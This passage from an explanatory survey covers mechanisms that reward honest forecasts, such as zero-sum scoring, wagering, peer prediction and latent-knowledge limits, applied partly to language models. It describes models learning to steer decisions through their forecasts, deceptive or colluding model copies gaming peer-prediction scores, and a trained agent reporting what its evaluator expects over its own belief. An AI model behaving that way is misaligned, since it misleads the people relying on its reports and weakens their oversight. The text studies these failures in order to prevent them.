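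With more than two outcomes, the purchase reveals only the expected value of the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that rewarding forecasts of anything else, such as the probability of a particular side effect, would give the agent a reason to recommend actions that are easy to predict. When there are several agents, none should be allowed to bet against the project, since an agent that profits from failure would benefit from a bad action. The manufacturer can measure her gain in money, but Hudson points out that many decision makers can't write down how much they value each outcome. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what they value or whether they can report it honestly.

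### Paying agents against one another

Hudson keeps both the symmetric score and the deterministic choice by using at least two agents. Each receives

reward = its own score − average score of the other agents

for the action taken. The rewards add up to zero, so a more predictable action no longer benefits the agents as a group. If both make the same forecast for heating, each gets zero, exactly as if they had made the same forecast for filtering.

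The decision maker acts on the most favorable forecast she receives for each action. Hudson's proof considers an equilibrium, a set of reports from which no agent can gain by changing its own reports alone. With two agents, each can get zero by copying the other, and the total is zero, so both must expect exactly zero. It remains to show that any lie that matters would let one of them earn more:

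- If both report 0.20 for filtering, the manufacturer heats the batch. Either agent can switch to the true 0.50, which makes her filter, and then expects to beat the other by 0.22.
- If both report 0.60 for heating, she heats the batch. Either agent can switch to the true 0.25 without changing her choice, because the other's 0.60 still counts, and then expects to beat the other by 0.25.

In every equilibrium, therefore, the agents report the truth about the best action and the manufacturer takes it. Hudson also proves the converse, that a symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum, so ordinary rewards for accuracy are unlikely to have it by accident. Honesty about the actions not taken doesn't affect the agents' rewards. If the manufacturer needs those forecasts as well, she can choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, without risking the dangerous ones.

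Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. He trained models to maximize their accuracy on the chosen action and deliberately let training account for how a forecast changed the choice. With the ordinary reward, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the decision maker's gains leveled off. With zero-sum rewards, both kept improving.

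In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the choice. Pairing each model with an identical copy of itself worked as well as removing the incentive to steer. Randomly switching off parts of a model to produce two different forecasts, then pairing those, reduced the steering faster and further. He suggests this is because the decision maker then tried a wider range of actions.

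The theory assumes that all the agents know the true probabilities, but the manufacturer's agents each hold different evidence. Suppose both agents know that filtering works half the time. Agent 1 also knows that heating will fail, while agent 2 honestly gives it a 0.40 chance of working. If the manufacturer averages the two forecasts for each action, agent 1 can report 0.01 for filtering and 0.12 for heating. The averages are then 0.255 and 0.26, so she heats the batch, and agent 1 outscores agent 2 by 0.38. Honest reports would have led her to filter and earned agent 1 a reward of zero, so it gains by steering her toward the action it knows most about, even though that action is useless.

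Acting on the most favorable forecast blocks this lie, but it also makes her ignore warnings. If agent 2 had honestly given heating 0.60, she would have heated the batch even though agent 1 had better information. Hudson says the main gap in the theory is the case where agents have different information. The experiment with two different forecasts from one model is encouraging, but those forecasts didn't come from separate evidence.

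The agents must also settle on a good equilibrium. Honest reporting is always one, but with three or more agents and averaged forecasts there can also be bad ones. Suppose ten agents all report 0.01 for filtering and 0.25 for heating. No single agent can raise the average for filtering enough to change the decision, so none of them gains by telling the truth. If groups of agents can change their reports together, nine of them could gain by telling the truth about filtering, while the tenth would lose. Hudson proves that only good equilibria remain in that case.

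Coordination among all the agents is more dangerous. If they share their rewards, or care about one another's as much as their own, their total reward is zero whatever they report, so the score no longer gives them any reason to be honest. Even a slight preference for one action could then determine what they report. Copies of one model might coordinate in this way without exchanging messages.

### Agents with a stake in the decision

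An agent may also care about the decision itself, as C did when it lowered its report from 0.11 to 0.05 to get the batch shipped. That lie raises C's expected Brier score by only 0.06², or 0.0036. If shipping is worth $100 to C, the manufacturer would have to pay about $28,000 per Brier point to make the lie unprofitable.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes a cheaper solution for a decision maker who knows the agent's interests. In his example, a mayor decides between a park and a banquet hall on the basis of a rain forecast, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor should pay

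compensation = proper reward − forecaster's benefit from the decision

The deduction cancels the benefit, so only the proper reward influences the forecast. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form. The mayor doesn't have to announce beforehand how she will use the forecast, as long as the forecaster can later check what she decided.

An agent that loses $100 through the deduction might prefer not to report at all. To make sure C takes part, the manufacturer must leave it at least as well off as it would be under its favorite decision. The cheapest way to do this is to pay C nothing if she ships the batch and $100 if she discards it. C then has no reason to lie, and a small proper reward on top gives it a reason to be accurate. But under this scheme the manufacturer pays the most to agents whose interests conflict most with hers. Boutilier therefore recommends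 consulting agents that have little at stake in the decision, have interests similar to the decision maker's, or have to report anyway.

She will rarely know an agent's interests exactly. If she knows each benefit to within $10 and always deducts, for example, the midpoint of her range, C can gain at most $10 by lying. With a reward of $1,000 per Brier point, C's best report is then within 0.10 of its belief. Lies that small can change her decision only when she is nearly indifferent between the two actions, so her loss from them is also limited.

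Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, assume that the decision maker knows only a limit on the agents' combined interests. They prove that no finite budget can then rule out manipulation if the decision depends on the reports at all. For a decision proportional to the average report, such as how much a city spends on flood barriers, the worst-case shift in the decision is roughly

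(agents' interests / budget) × slope² / number of agents

where the slope is how strongly the decision responds to the average. Doubling the budget or the number of agents halves the shift, while doubling the slope quadruples it. Wüthrich and colleagues come close to this limit with payments that reward accuracy most where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. Adding agents looks like the cheap option, but if the budget stays the same, each agent has less reason to work on its forecast.

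Bribery is easier to prevent than dishonesty from agents who already have a stake in the decision. Someone who bribes an agent has to outbid the reward for accuracy, and if the reward budget is large enough, this costs more than the changed decision is worth to the briber. A rational briber then pays nothing, and the agents report honestly.

### Wagers that become weights

The decision maker can also use rewards to judge how much weight to give each agent. In a wagering mechanism, every agent reports a probability and stakes an amount on it, and the stakes serve as the weights when the probabilities are pooled. An agent with good evidence on a question can raise its stake on that question, whereas weights based on past results change only after an outcome.

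The standard mechanism pays

stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score of all agents)

where a higher score is better. An agent that expects to beat the average should stake as much as it can, and any other agent should stake nothing. Such all-or-nothing stakes make crude weights. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payment to

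stake × (own score − score of the other agents − c × stake)

where c is a constant. The last term makes large stakes increasingly expensive, so the best stake is the agent's expected advantage divided by 2c, or zero if it expects to do worse than the others. Suppose c is one half, the score is 1 minus the Brier score, and A, which believes 0.60, expects the other agents to report 0.20. A expects a Brier score of 0.24 for itself and 0.40 for the others, so it should stake 0.16.

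The comparison score doesn't depend on A's report, so reporting 0.60 is best for A whatever it stakes and whatever the others do. If A changes its mind after seeing their reports, reporting its new probability is best. However, the decision maker may have to subsidize the agents, by at most 0.5 per question with the settings in this example, however many agents take part.

Luo and colleagues offer two ways to score the other agents. The first averages their scores, which lets an agent with no knowledge make a guaranteed profit when the others disagree. If two others report 0.20 and 0.80 with equal stakes, their Brier scores average 0.34 whatever happens. An agent that reports 0.50 always scores 0.25, which is 0.09 better because lower Brier scores are better. The second scores the others' average forecast, here also 0.50, which removes the guaranteed profit. But an agent may then gain when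 another agent's forecast improves.

Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialized in medicine. The models' forecasts stayed fixed. A small added network set the stake based on each model's internal state, and the researchers trained this network on the payouts. The table compares the accuracy (%) of the first version of the mechanism with that of other ways of weighting the models. The last column shows the accuracy with weights from a network that had access to all the models' internal states at once.

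| Agents and questions | Equal weights | Weights from confidence | Weights from stakes | Centrally learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model, one with the relevant abstract | 71.7 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Four different models, medical exams | 76.5 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| Four different models, general exams | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Four different models, one with a relevant abstract and one with an irrelevant one | 74.6 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

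The stakes came close to the centrally learned weights, and nobody had to inspect the models. The stakes helped most when one agent had evidence that the others lacked. When all the models saw only the question, there was little or no gain over the best single model, which scored 79.8% on the medical exams and 87.2% on the general ones.

Weighting agents by their stakes can work better than weighting them by their confidence. Luo and colleagues tested this on forecasting questions for which the evidence often made the correct forecast less certain, so the informed agent was also the less confident one. With four agents, the pooled forecast's average total variation distance from the correct probabilities (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.44 with confidence weights, 0.33 with equal weights and 0.09 with stakes. But with twelve agents, only one of them informed, the distance for stakes rose to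 0.24, compared with 0.08 for centrally learned weights. The stakes of the eleven uninformed agents were small but probably added up.

The main version of the mechanism uses a linear pool, so in the medicine example no set of stakes could raise the pooled probability past A's 0.60. On the medical exams, calibrating all four models before pooling raised accuracy to 82.5% but increased the pool's average calibration error from 0.076 to 0.106. One would expect this increase if averaging made the calibrated forecasts too cautious. A geometric pool of the uncalibrated models, weighted by stakes, had an error of 0.021.

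The experiment tested the weights but not the guarantee of honesty, because the models could not change their forecasts to increase their payout. On the general exams, all four models lost slightly on average, so they would have done better to stake nothing. The guarantee also applies only to agents whose sole goal is the payout. An agent that badly wants the batch shipped could accept a loss and stake a large amount on a false report, which would give it most of the weight in the pool. The manufacturer should therefore cap the stakes.

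### Rewards for a model that can't be paid

A reward affects a language model through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to make behavior that scored well more likely. After training, a promised payment is only text in the prompt. That text can still affect the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues' agents, for example, stated higher confidence when their prompts described a payoff. But no theorem guarantees that a model will respond to such text as a rational agent would.

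What a model learns depends on whether its training rewards it for influencing outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several common training methods lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, because each update treats the observed outcomes as given and moves the forecast toward them. In the bank example, suppose each new forecast equals the actual probability that the previous forecast produced. A forecast that starts below 0.6 then settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

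Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to steer decisions. It might compare possible forecasts by their expected score before choosing one. It might learn from historical data to seek accuracy, then find after deployment that its forecasts affect what happens. Developers or market competition might also select the models with the best scores, without any training on influence.

The manufacturer could cause this kind of selection herself by keeping the agents with the best records. If the agents advise on different batches, the one that makes filtering look worse than it is scores −0.56 on average and the honest one −0.69, so she would keep the dishonest agent. Hudson's zero-sum reward suggests that she could avoid this by comparing agents only on their forecasts for the same action on the same batch. Both agents would report 0.25 for heating, so the dishonest one would lose its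 advantage.

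## Rewarding honesty when the truth is never observed

The payments in the previous section depend on an outcome. If the manufacturer destroys a batch untested, or wants to know whether filtering would have saved a batch that she heated, she has no outcome to score the reports against. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods that instead compare agents' reports with one another. These methods are worth using only when checking is impossible, because a proper score still works if there is a small chance of a check. If the manufacturer tests a random 5% of batches and multiplies the rewards for those by 20, each agent expects the same reward as if she tested them all.

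### Predicting another agent's report

Suppose two agents each test a separate sample of the same batch with a test like A's, which is positive for 90% of contaminated batches and 15% of clean ones. The prior probability of contamination is 0.2, and the results are conditionally independent given the batch's true state. The simplest scheme pays the agents when their answers match. This works here because an agent with a positive result assigns probability 0.60 to the other agent's result also being positive. But if only 5% of batches were contaminated, that probability would be 0.33, and the agent would do better to report "negative" whatever its test showed.

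Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 with peer prediction. The manufacturer turns each agent's answer into a forecast of the other agent's answer and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. With a prior of 0.2, an answer of "positive" becomes a 0.60 probability that the other agent will report "positive", and an answer of "negative" becomes a 0.17 probability of the same report. If the other agent is honest, the expected Brier scores are as follows.

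| Agent's own test | Reports "positive" | Reports "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Negative | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Lower scores are better, so each agent does best by being honest if the other is, which makes honesty an equilibrium. The manufacturer doesn't need to find out whether the batch was contaminated, but she does need to know the prior and the accuracy of the tests.

The agents' evidence must also be related. In the earlier example with two fair coins, neither agent's coin gives any information about the other's, so comparing their reports can't reward honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that failed because it scored each grader against a statistic that was independent of what the grader had seen.

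### When every agent gives the same answer

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. Both agents could always report "negative", or both could always report "positive", and neither would gain by changing its reports alone. Both patterns also score better than honesty, which has an average Brier score of 0.17. If both agents always report "negative", each one's forecast gives a probability of 0.17 to a "positive" report that is never made, for a score of 0.03. If both always report "positive", the score is 0.16.

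In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann reviews, Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly. The workers soon settled into an equilibrium of false reports that paid more, while a control group with a fixed payment reported more truthfully. This was a hard test for the method because the game made coordination easy and honesty took no effort.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) make uninformative answers pay less by using several questions:

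reward = agreement on the same batch − agreement across different batches

Each term is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't. Honest agents agree on the same batch 76% of the time and across different batches 58% of the time, so they earn 0.76 − 0.58 = 0.18 on average. Agents that always report "negative" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

Schoenebeck and Yu's source-differential method needs only one question but three roles. An expert predicts the report of one agent, the target, before and after seeing the report of another, the source. The source earns

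reward = ln P(target's report | source's report) − ln P(target's report)

In the example, honest sources earn 0.09 on average. If everyone always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without help and the source earns zero. The agents don't know which of them will be the source and which the target, so both have a reason to be informative. But under either method, two agents that both reverse their answers earn as much as two honest ones.

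### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the need to know the prior. Each agent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The answer earns

information score = ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the agents' predictions. A second score rewards agents for predicting the shares accurately.

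Suppose many agents each test their own sample from a batch. Those with a positive result predict that 60% of the group will report "positive", and those with a negative result predict 17%. If the batch is contaminated, 90% report "positive" but the group's prediction is 53%, so that answer scores 0.53. If the batch is clean, 15% report "positive" but the group's prediction is 21%, so it scores −0.32. An agent with a positive test therefore expects to score 0.19 if it reports honestly and −0.82 if it lies. An agent with a negative test expects 0.09 if it reports honestly and −0.30 if it lies. The method works because agents with the opposite evidence underestimate how common the right answer will be.

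The proof assumes that the agents share a prior, interpret evidence in the same way and have conditionally independent evidence. Lehmann notes that published data often show people starting from very different priors. The group must also be large enough for the actual shares to be close to their expected values, though later versions need only two or three agents. Agents must also choose from a list of answers, so the manufacturer can't use the method directly to elicit a probability.

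Most experiments on people did not explain the scoring and told participants only that honesty would earn them the most. According to Lehmann, this makes people more honest, but it tests the effect of the statement rather than the effect of the truth serum.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market for probabilities that needs no outcome. Agents make forecasts in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and after every forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast, f, then takes the place of the outcome. An agent that changed the forecast from s to r receives

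payment = f × ln(r/s) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))

In the medicine example, A, B and C would announce 0.60, 0.82 and 0.69. A earns 0.55 for raising the forecast from the prior of 0.2. B loses 0.03 because C's evidence partly reversed B's change. If B announced 0.95 instead, C would trust it and announce 0.90, and B would earn 0.22.

To remove this incentive to exaggerate, the market pays the last few agents a flat fee, so that enough new evidence arrives after every scored forecast to correct a lie. Agents that all repeat the same forecast earn nothing. Honesty is an equilibrium if the agents are rational, share a prior and have conditionally independent evidence, and if enough of them are well informed. Brown and McCormick (2026) concluded in *Carroll Mechanisms* that such markets, when used for group decisions, are truthful only with a common prior.

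An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021) supports the idea of scoring agents against a better-informed forecast. They recruited 1,284 people online and told some that they would earn the most by predicting superforecasters' predictions. Lehmann reports that these participants were more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy, and not significantly less accurate than those scored on outcomes. However, the superforecasters had been scored on outcomes, which a decision maker can't arrange if the outcomes are never observed.

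### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the source-differential method to language models. Each participating model answers a question in free text, and a separate expert model calculates how probable each answer is with and without seeing another answer. Every participant serves as a source for the others. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to assign probabilities to text.

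The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and a model with only 135 million parameters as the expert. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

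Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. A model acting as judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so an honest participant helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly, while a strong expert gains little from either.

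The same effect makes peer prediction unreliable when the expert is strong. The next table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether answers were right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
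| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A wide gap isn't a dependable guide either. In another test, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The 81% came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring 1.5-billion-parameter participants. That expert did better than its 3-billion-parameter relative with all six participant models. The manufacturer would therefore have to choose an expert by trying several on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

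The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also differed by subject. It was 0.80 across subjects within mathematics, but −0.56 for general knowledge.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to change their answers to please a user. They treated 64 answers from one model to the same question as the group of respondents. When the user stated an opinion, a 3-billion-parameter model changed 23% of its answers to 100 true-or-false test questions before training and 4% after. Its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

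Only one of four other models improved significantly on these questions. Training eventually made that model give the same answer to everything, so the researchers had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version. The experiments also cast doubt on the theoretical explanation. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as using the full score, even though that reward doesn't depend on the model's answer. A variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty for small groups didn't reduce the problem.

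### Shared misconceptions and shared lies

Peer prediction rewards agents for reports that predict one another, even if those reports may not be true. Suppose half of the manufacturer's batches come in blue boxes, and both agents report "positive" for blue boxes and "negative" for the rest. They always agree on the same batch and agree half the time across different batches, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's method pays them 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honesty. The source-differential reward rises from 0.09 to 0.69. The proofs that honesty earns the highest reward don't cover this case, because they assume agents base their reports only on their own evidence about the question.

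A shared misconception can have the same effect without coordination. If three of four agents have learned the same falsehood, the answer of one helps the expert predict the answers of the other two. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can still score higher, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But this requires the source's answer to help the expert anticipate the mistake, and a correct answer alone may not.

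The truth serum can favor an informed minority. If 20% of agents give the correct answer and the group predicted that only 11% would, that answer earns a positive score. If the agents who believe the false answer overestimate how many others will disagree with them, the correct answer scores lower than the false one. If every agent believes the false answer and expects the others to believe it too, they all score zero, so the reward does nothing to correct them.

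Language models often share mistakes, as the measured error correlations showed. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) attributes such failures to models making the same mistakes. Polling rewards agreement more directly than the methods in this section do, but any method that uses other agents' reports in place of the truth is vulnerable to shared mistakes.

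Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of a model, with one, two or three of them instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher in an evenly split group, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues guarantee honesty only against an agent that lies alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

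Most of these methods assume that an agent wants only the reward, which is a further problem when the agent also cares about the decision. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer-prediction model that allowed for outside interests. Lehmann describes one from 2025, called peer betting, that treats such an interest as a loss from telling the truth. In this model, larger rewards make agents more truthful.

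### Eliciting latent knowledge

Peer prediction gives an agent a reason to be honest when its reward depends on its report. A developer may also want a model to answer honestly when there is no reward, including about things nobody can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves two limits on training such a model. The paper counts an answer as honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. In training, an evaluator rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's best guess.

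Suppose the manufacturer trains an agent on batches that her laboratory can test, and later asks it about a new toxin that the laboratory can't detect. The agent might have learned to report whether a batch is contaminated, or to report what the laboratory would find. During training, these two policies give the same answers.

The first theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes during training, which the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that earns the highest possible reward is then dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer even where it believes something else. In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An agent that predicts the evaluator then earns the same reward in training as an honest agent, so a training procedure with no preference between them could produce either. The theorem doesn't show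 that the dishonest agent is likely.

Both results assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent gives a single best answer instead of a probability. The first also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward.

The theorems are about training one agent, so they don't directly settle whether a group could avoid the problem. But the evaluator doesn't have to be a person, and the lemma behind the second theorem applies to any training reward. That includes peer-prediction scores used to train one agent while the other agents stay the same. If those agents would also miss the new toxin, an agent that has learned to say whatever best predicts their reports may call the batch clean while believing it is contaminated. It could have received exactly as much reward as an honest agent throughout training.

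Adding agents helps only if some of them have evidence that would reveal the toxin, because the reward then goes wrong in fewer situations. The second theorem also does not rule out training methods that distinguish the two kinds of agent by something other than their answers, for example by examining a model's internal computations.

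## Turning the reports into a decision

To act on a pooled probability, the decision maker also has to know what each mistake would cost. Suppose discarding a batch costs C and shipping a contaminated one costs L. If the probability of contamination is p, shipping costs pL on average, so the manufacturer should discard the batch when

p > C/L

Her costs are 1 and 2, so her threshold is one half. She would therefore wrongly ship the batch at the average of 0.38 but discard it at the full-evidence probability of 0.69.

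If shipping a contaminated batch cost 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.05, and she would discard the batch under all four pooling rules applied earlier. If it cost 1.25, the threshold would be 0.80, and she would ship the batch under all four. Using the average instead of the full evidence changes her decision only when shipping a contaminated batch costs between about 1.4 and 2.6 times as much as discarding one.

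Counting correct decisions at one threshold is a poor test of a pooling rule. Tammet and colleagues instead plot each rule's avoidable cost at every threshold in a Murphy diagram. The avoidable cost is how much more the decision maker pays than she would have if she had known the truth. If a missed fault costs 1 and the precaution costs c, the avoidable cost is c for an unnecessary precaution and 1 − c for a missed fault. Acting on the correct probability gives the lowest average cost at every threshold. A rule that gives a different probability has a higher average cost at thresholds between the two.

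Proper scores add up these costs over all thresholds. If a batch is contaminated and the pooled probability is q, the decision maker misses the fault at every threshold from q to 1, and

2 × ∫ (1 − c) dc, from c = q to c = 1, equals (1 − q)²

which is the Brier score. It gives all thresholds equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. As *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) points out, choosing any proper score amounts to assuming a particular set of costs. A manufacturer with a threshold of 0.05 should therefore check how a rule performs near 0.05. If one probability serves several decisions, *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) suggests giving each threshold the largest weight that any plausible use would give it, rescaling the weights, and setting a minimum so that no part of the scale is neglected.

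### One number or a range

If 0.69 is the correct probability given all the evidence, the spread of the reports makes no difference to the choice between shipping and discarding. But the manufacturer may not trust her pooling rule, in which case she could preserve the disagreement by pooling the reports into a set of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two ways to do this. Convex pooling keeps every weighted average of the agents' probabilities, here every value from 0.11 to 0.60, while non-convex pooling keeps only the three reports.

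A range of probabilities needs its own decision rule. Under maximality, one action is better than another only if it has the lower expected cost at every probability in the range. Shipping has an expected cost of 0.22 at one end and 1.20 at the other, while discarding always costs 1, so neither action is better. Under Γ-maximin, a more cautious rule, the manufacturer chooses the action with the lower worst-case expected cost, which is discarding. Elkin and Pettigrew also treat the ends of the range as betting prices. A group that wants no member to regret a bet should pay at most 0.11 for a ticket that pays 1 if the batch is contaminated, and sell one for at least 0.60. Between those prices it should neither buy nor sell, but the manufacturer can't abstain in the same way because it has to either ship the batch or discard it.

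Elkin and Pettigrew object that one agent with extreme opinions can widen the range to between 0.01 and 0.99, and that neither pooling method has weights to discount such an agent. In the medicine example, Γ-maximin discards the batch whenever any report exceeds one half, so a dishonest agent could get every batch discarded by always reporting 0.51.

Convex pooling has another problem, which non-convex pooling avoids. Averaging probabilities can create correlations that no agent believes in. In one example, two people agree that a coin toss and the weather are unrelated but disagree about the chances of heads and of rain. When they average their joint probabilities, heads and rain become correlated. If they still price some bets as though the two were unrelated, a bookmaker can trade with them so that they lose $52.50 whatever happens.

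For the manufacturer, the most serious fault is that the range ends at 0.60 and so excludes the right answer, 0.69. If shipping a contaminated batch cost 1.6, shipping would cost less on average than discarding at every probability in the range, and both decision rules would lead the manufacturer to ship. At 0.69, though, shipping would cost 1.11 on average and discarding only 1.

She would learn more from a range that reflects her doubts about the pooling. Suppose she knows only that her agents all started from the same prior, somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25. The prior-corrected product then gives a probability between 0.56 and 0.82, and she should discard the batch anywhere in that range. But if the temperature log added nothing to what the lab test had already shown, the probability would be 0.43 and she should ship. Her decision therefore depends much more on whether the log and the test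 overlap as evidence than on the exact prior.

### More evidence or a second opinion

More evidence is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. At 0.69, the manufacturer discards the batch at a cost of 1. Suppose she could run a second lab test like A's on a separate sample, with a conditionally independent result. A positive result would raise the probability to 0.93 and she would still discard the batch, but a negative result would lower it to 0.21 and she would ship. Her expected cost would fall from 1 to 0.81, so the test is worth buying at any price below 0.19. Another supplier record like C's would be worth nothing, because a good record would lower the probability only to 0.53 and a bad one would raise it. She would discard the batch in both cases.

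She could also refer the batch to an inspector. If the inspector always finds the truth and charges 0.2, referring costs p + 0.2 on average, because she then discards only contaminated batches. Shipping costs 2p and discarding costs 1, so she should ship when p is below 0.20, discard when it is above 0.80, and refer the batch in between. C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) review it in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If a mistake costs 1 and a referral costs λ, the system should act only when its preferred answer has a probability of at least 1 − λ.

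Referral also makes small lies less effective. C's false report of 0.05 lowered the pooled probability from 0.69 to 0.49, but with an inspector available, either pooled probability leads to a referral. C would have to report about 0.01 to get the batch shipped.

But if the inspector is wrong about 10% of batches, the effective cost of a referral rises to 0.3, and the manufacturer should refer only between 0.30 and 0.70. Lin and colleagues emphasize that a system should refer the cases where the person is expected to do better by more than the fee, which aren't necessarily the ones where the system is least certain. When an agent works in steps, help is worth most before an irreversible one. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves for one model of such work that the best threshold for asking changes as the work proceeds. The extra loss from using estimated probabilities depends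 on how well calibrated they are, and confident mistakes add the most to it.

The manufacturer could let the agents decide when to refer a case, but agents differ widely in how they weigh mistakes against referrals. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act or refer the case. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and two other models would still have referred most cases at 100%.

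DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a mistake cost four times as much as a referral, which made the correct threshold 75%. GPT-5-mini then made the right choice in 76% of cases, up from 65%, and in 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model hardly improved unless it could reason first. After training on worked calculations, it made almost no errors, but when it wasn't told the accuracy, it made up a figure and was right only 84% of the time. Stronger models now exist, but the manufacturer can avoid the problem altogether by asking for probabilities and applying the threshold herself.

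### Conformal social choice

A fixed threshold is only as good as the probabilities it is applied to. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use a method called conformal prediction to get a guarantee that doesn't require calibrated agents. Three language models debated multiple-choice questions, with either four or ten options, over four rounds. In each round every model gave a probability for each option, and the system averaged these with equal weights. Questions with known answers then determined which options to keep:

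1. For each of n such questions, subtract the pooled probability of the correct answer from 1. A high score means that the group considered the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the decision maker will accept.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is no higher than that.

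With 99 known answers and α = 0.05, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the system keeps every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.10. If one option remains, the system acts alone. If several remain, it refers the question to a person, with the list of options. If none remains, a person reviews the whole case.

The guarantee holds because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old and new scores. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being in the first 95, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct answer. Poor probabilities make the sets larger but don't invalidate the guarantee.

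The sets contained the correct answer 93.0–97.6% of the time when the target was 95%. Debate itself was a weak safeguard. In the eight subjects with ten options per question, the models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer on 23.9% of them. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, the models reached 586 unanimous wrong verdicts. The table shows how many unanimous verdicts the method flagged by keeping more than one option.

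| Subject | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 31.9% |

About 4% of the unanimous verdicts that the conformal method didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous verdicts. But results varied widely between subjects. In law, the method caught nearly every error by referring nearly everything, with almost seven options left on average, while in mathematics it missed most of the few errors. A much simpler rule, which acts only if the top option has a pooled probability of at least 0.95, caught 79.4% of the wrong verdicts and flagged only 26.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules do about as well. The conformal method's advantages are the guarantee and the list of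 remaining options.

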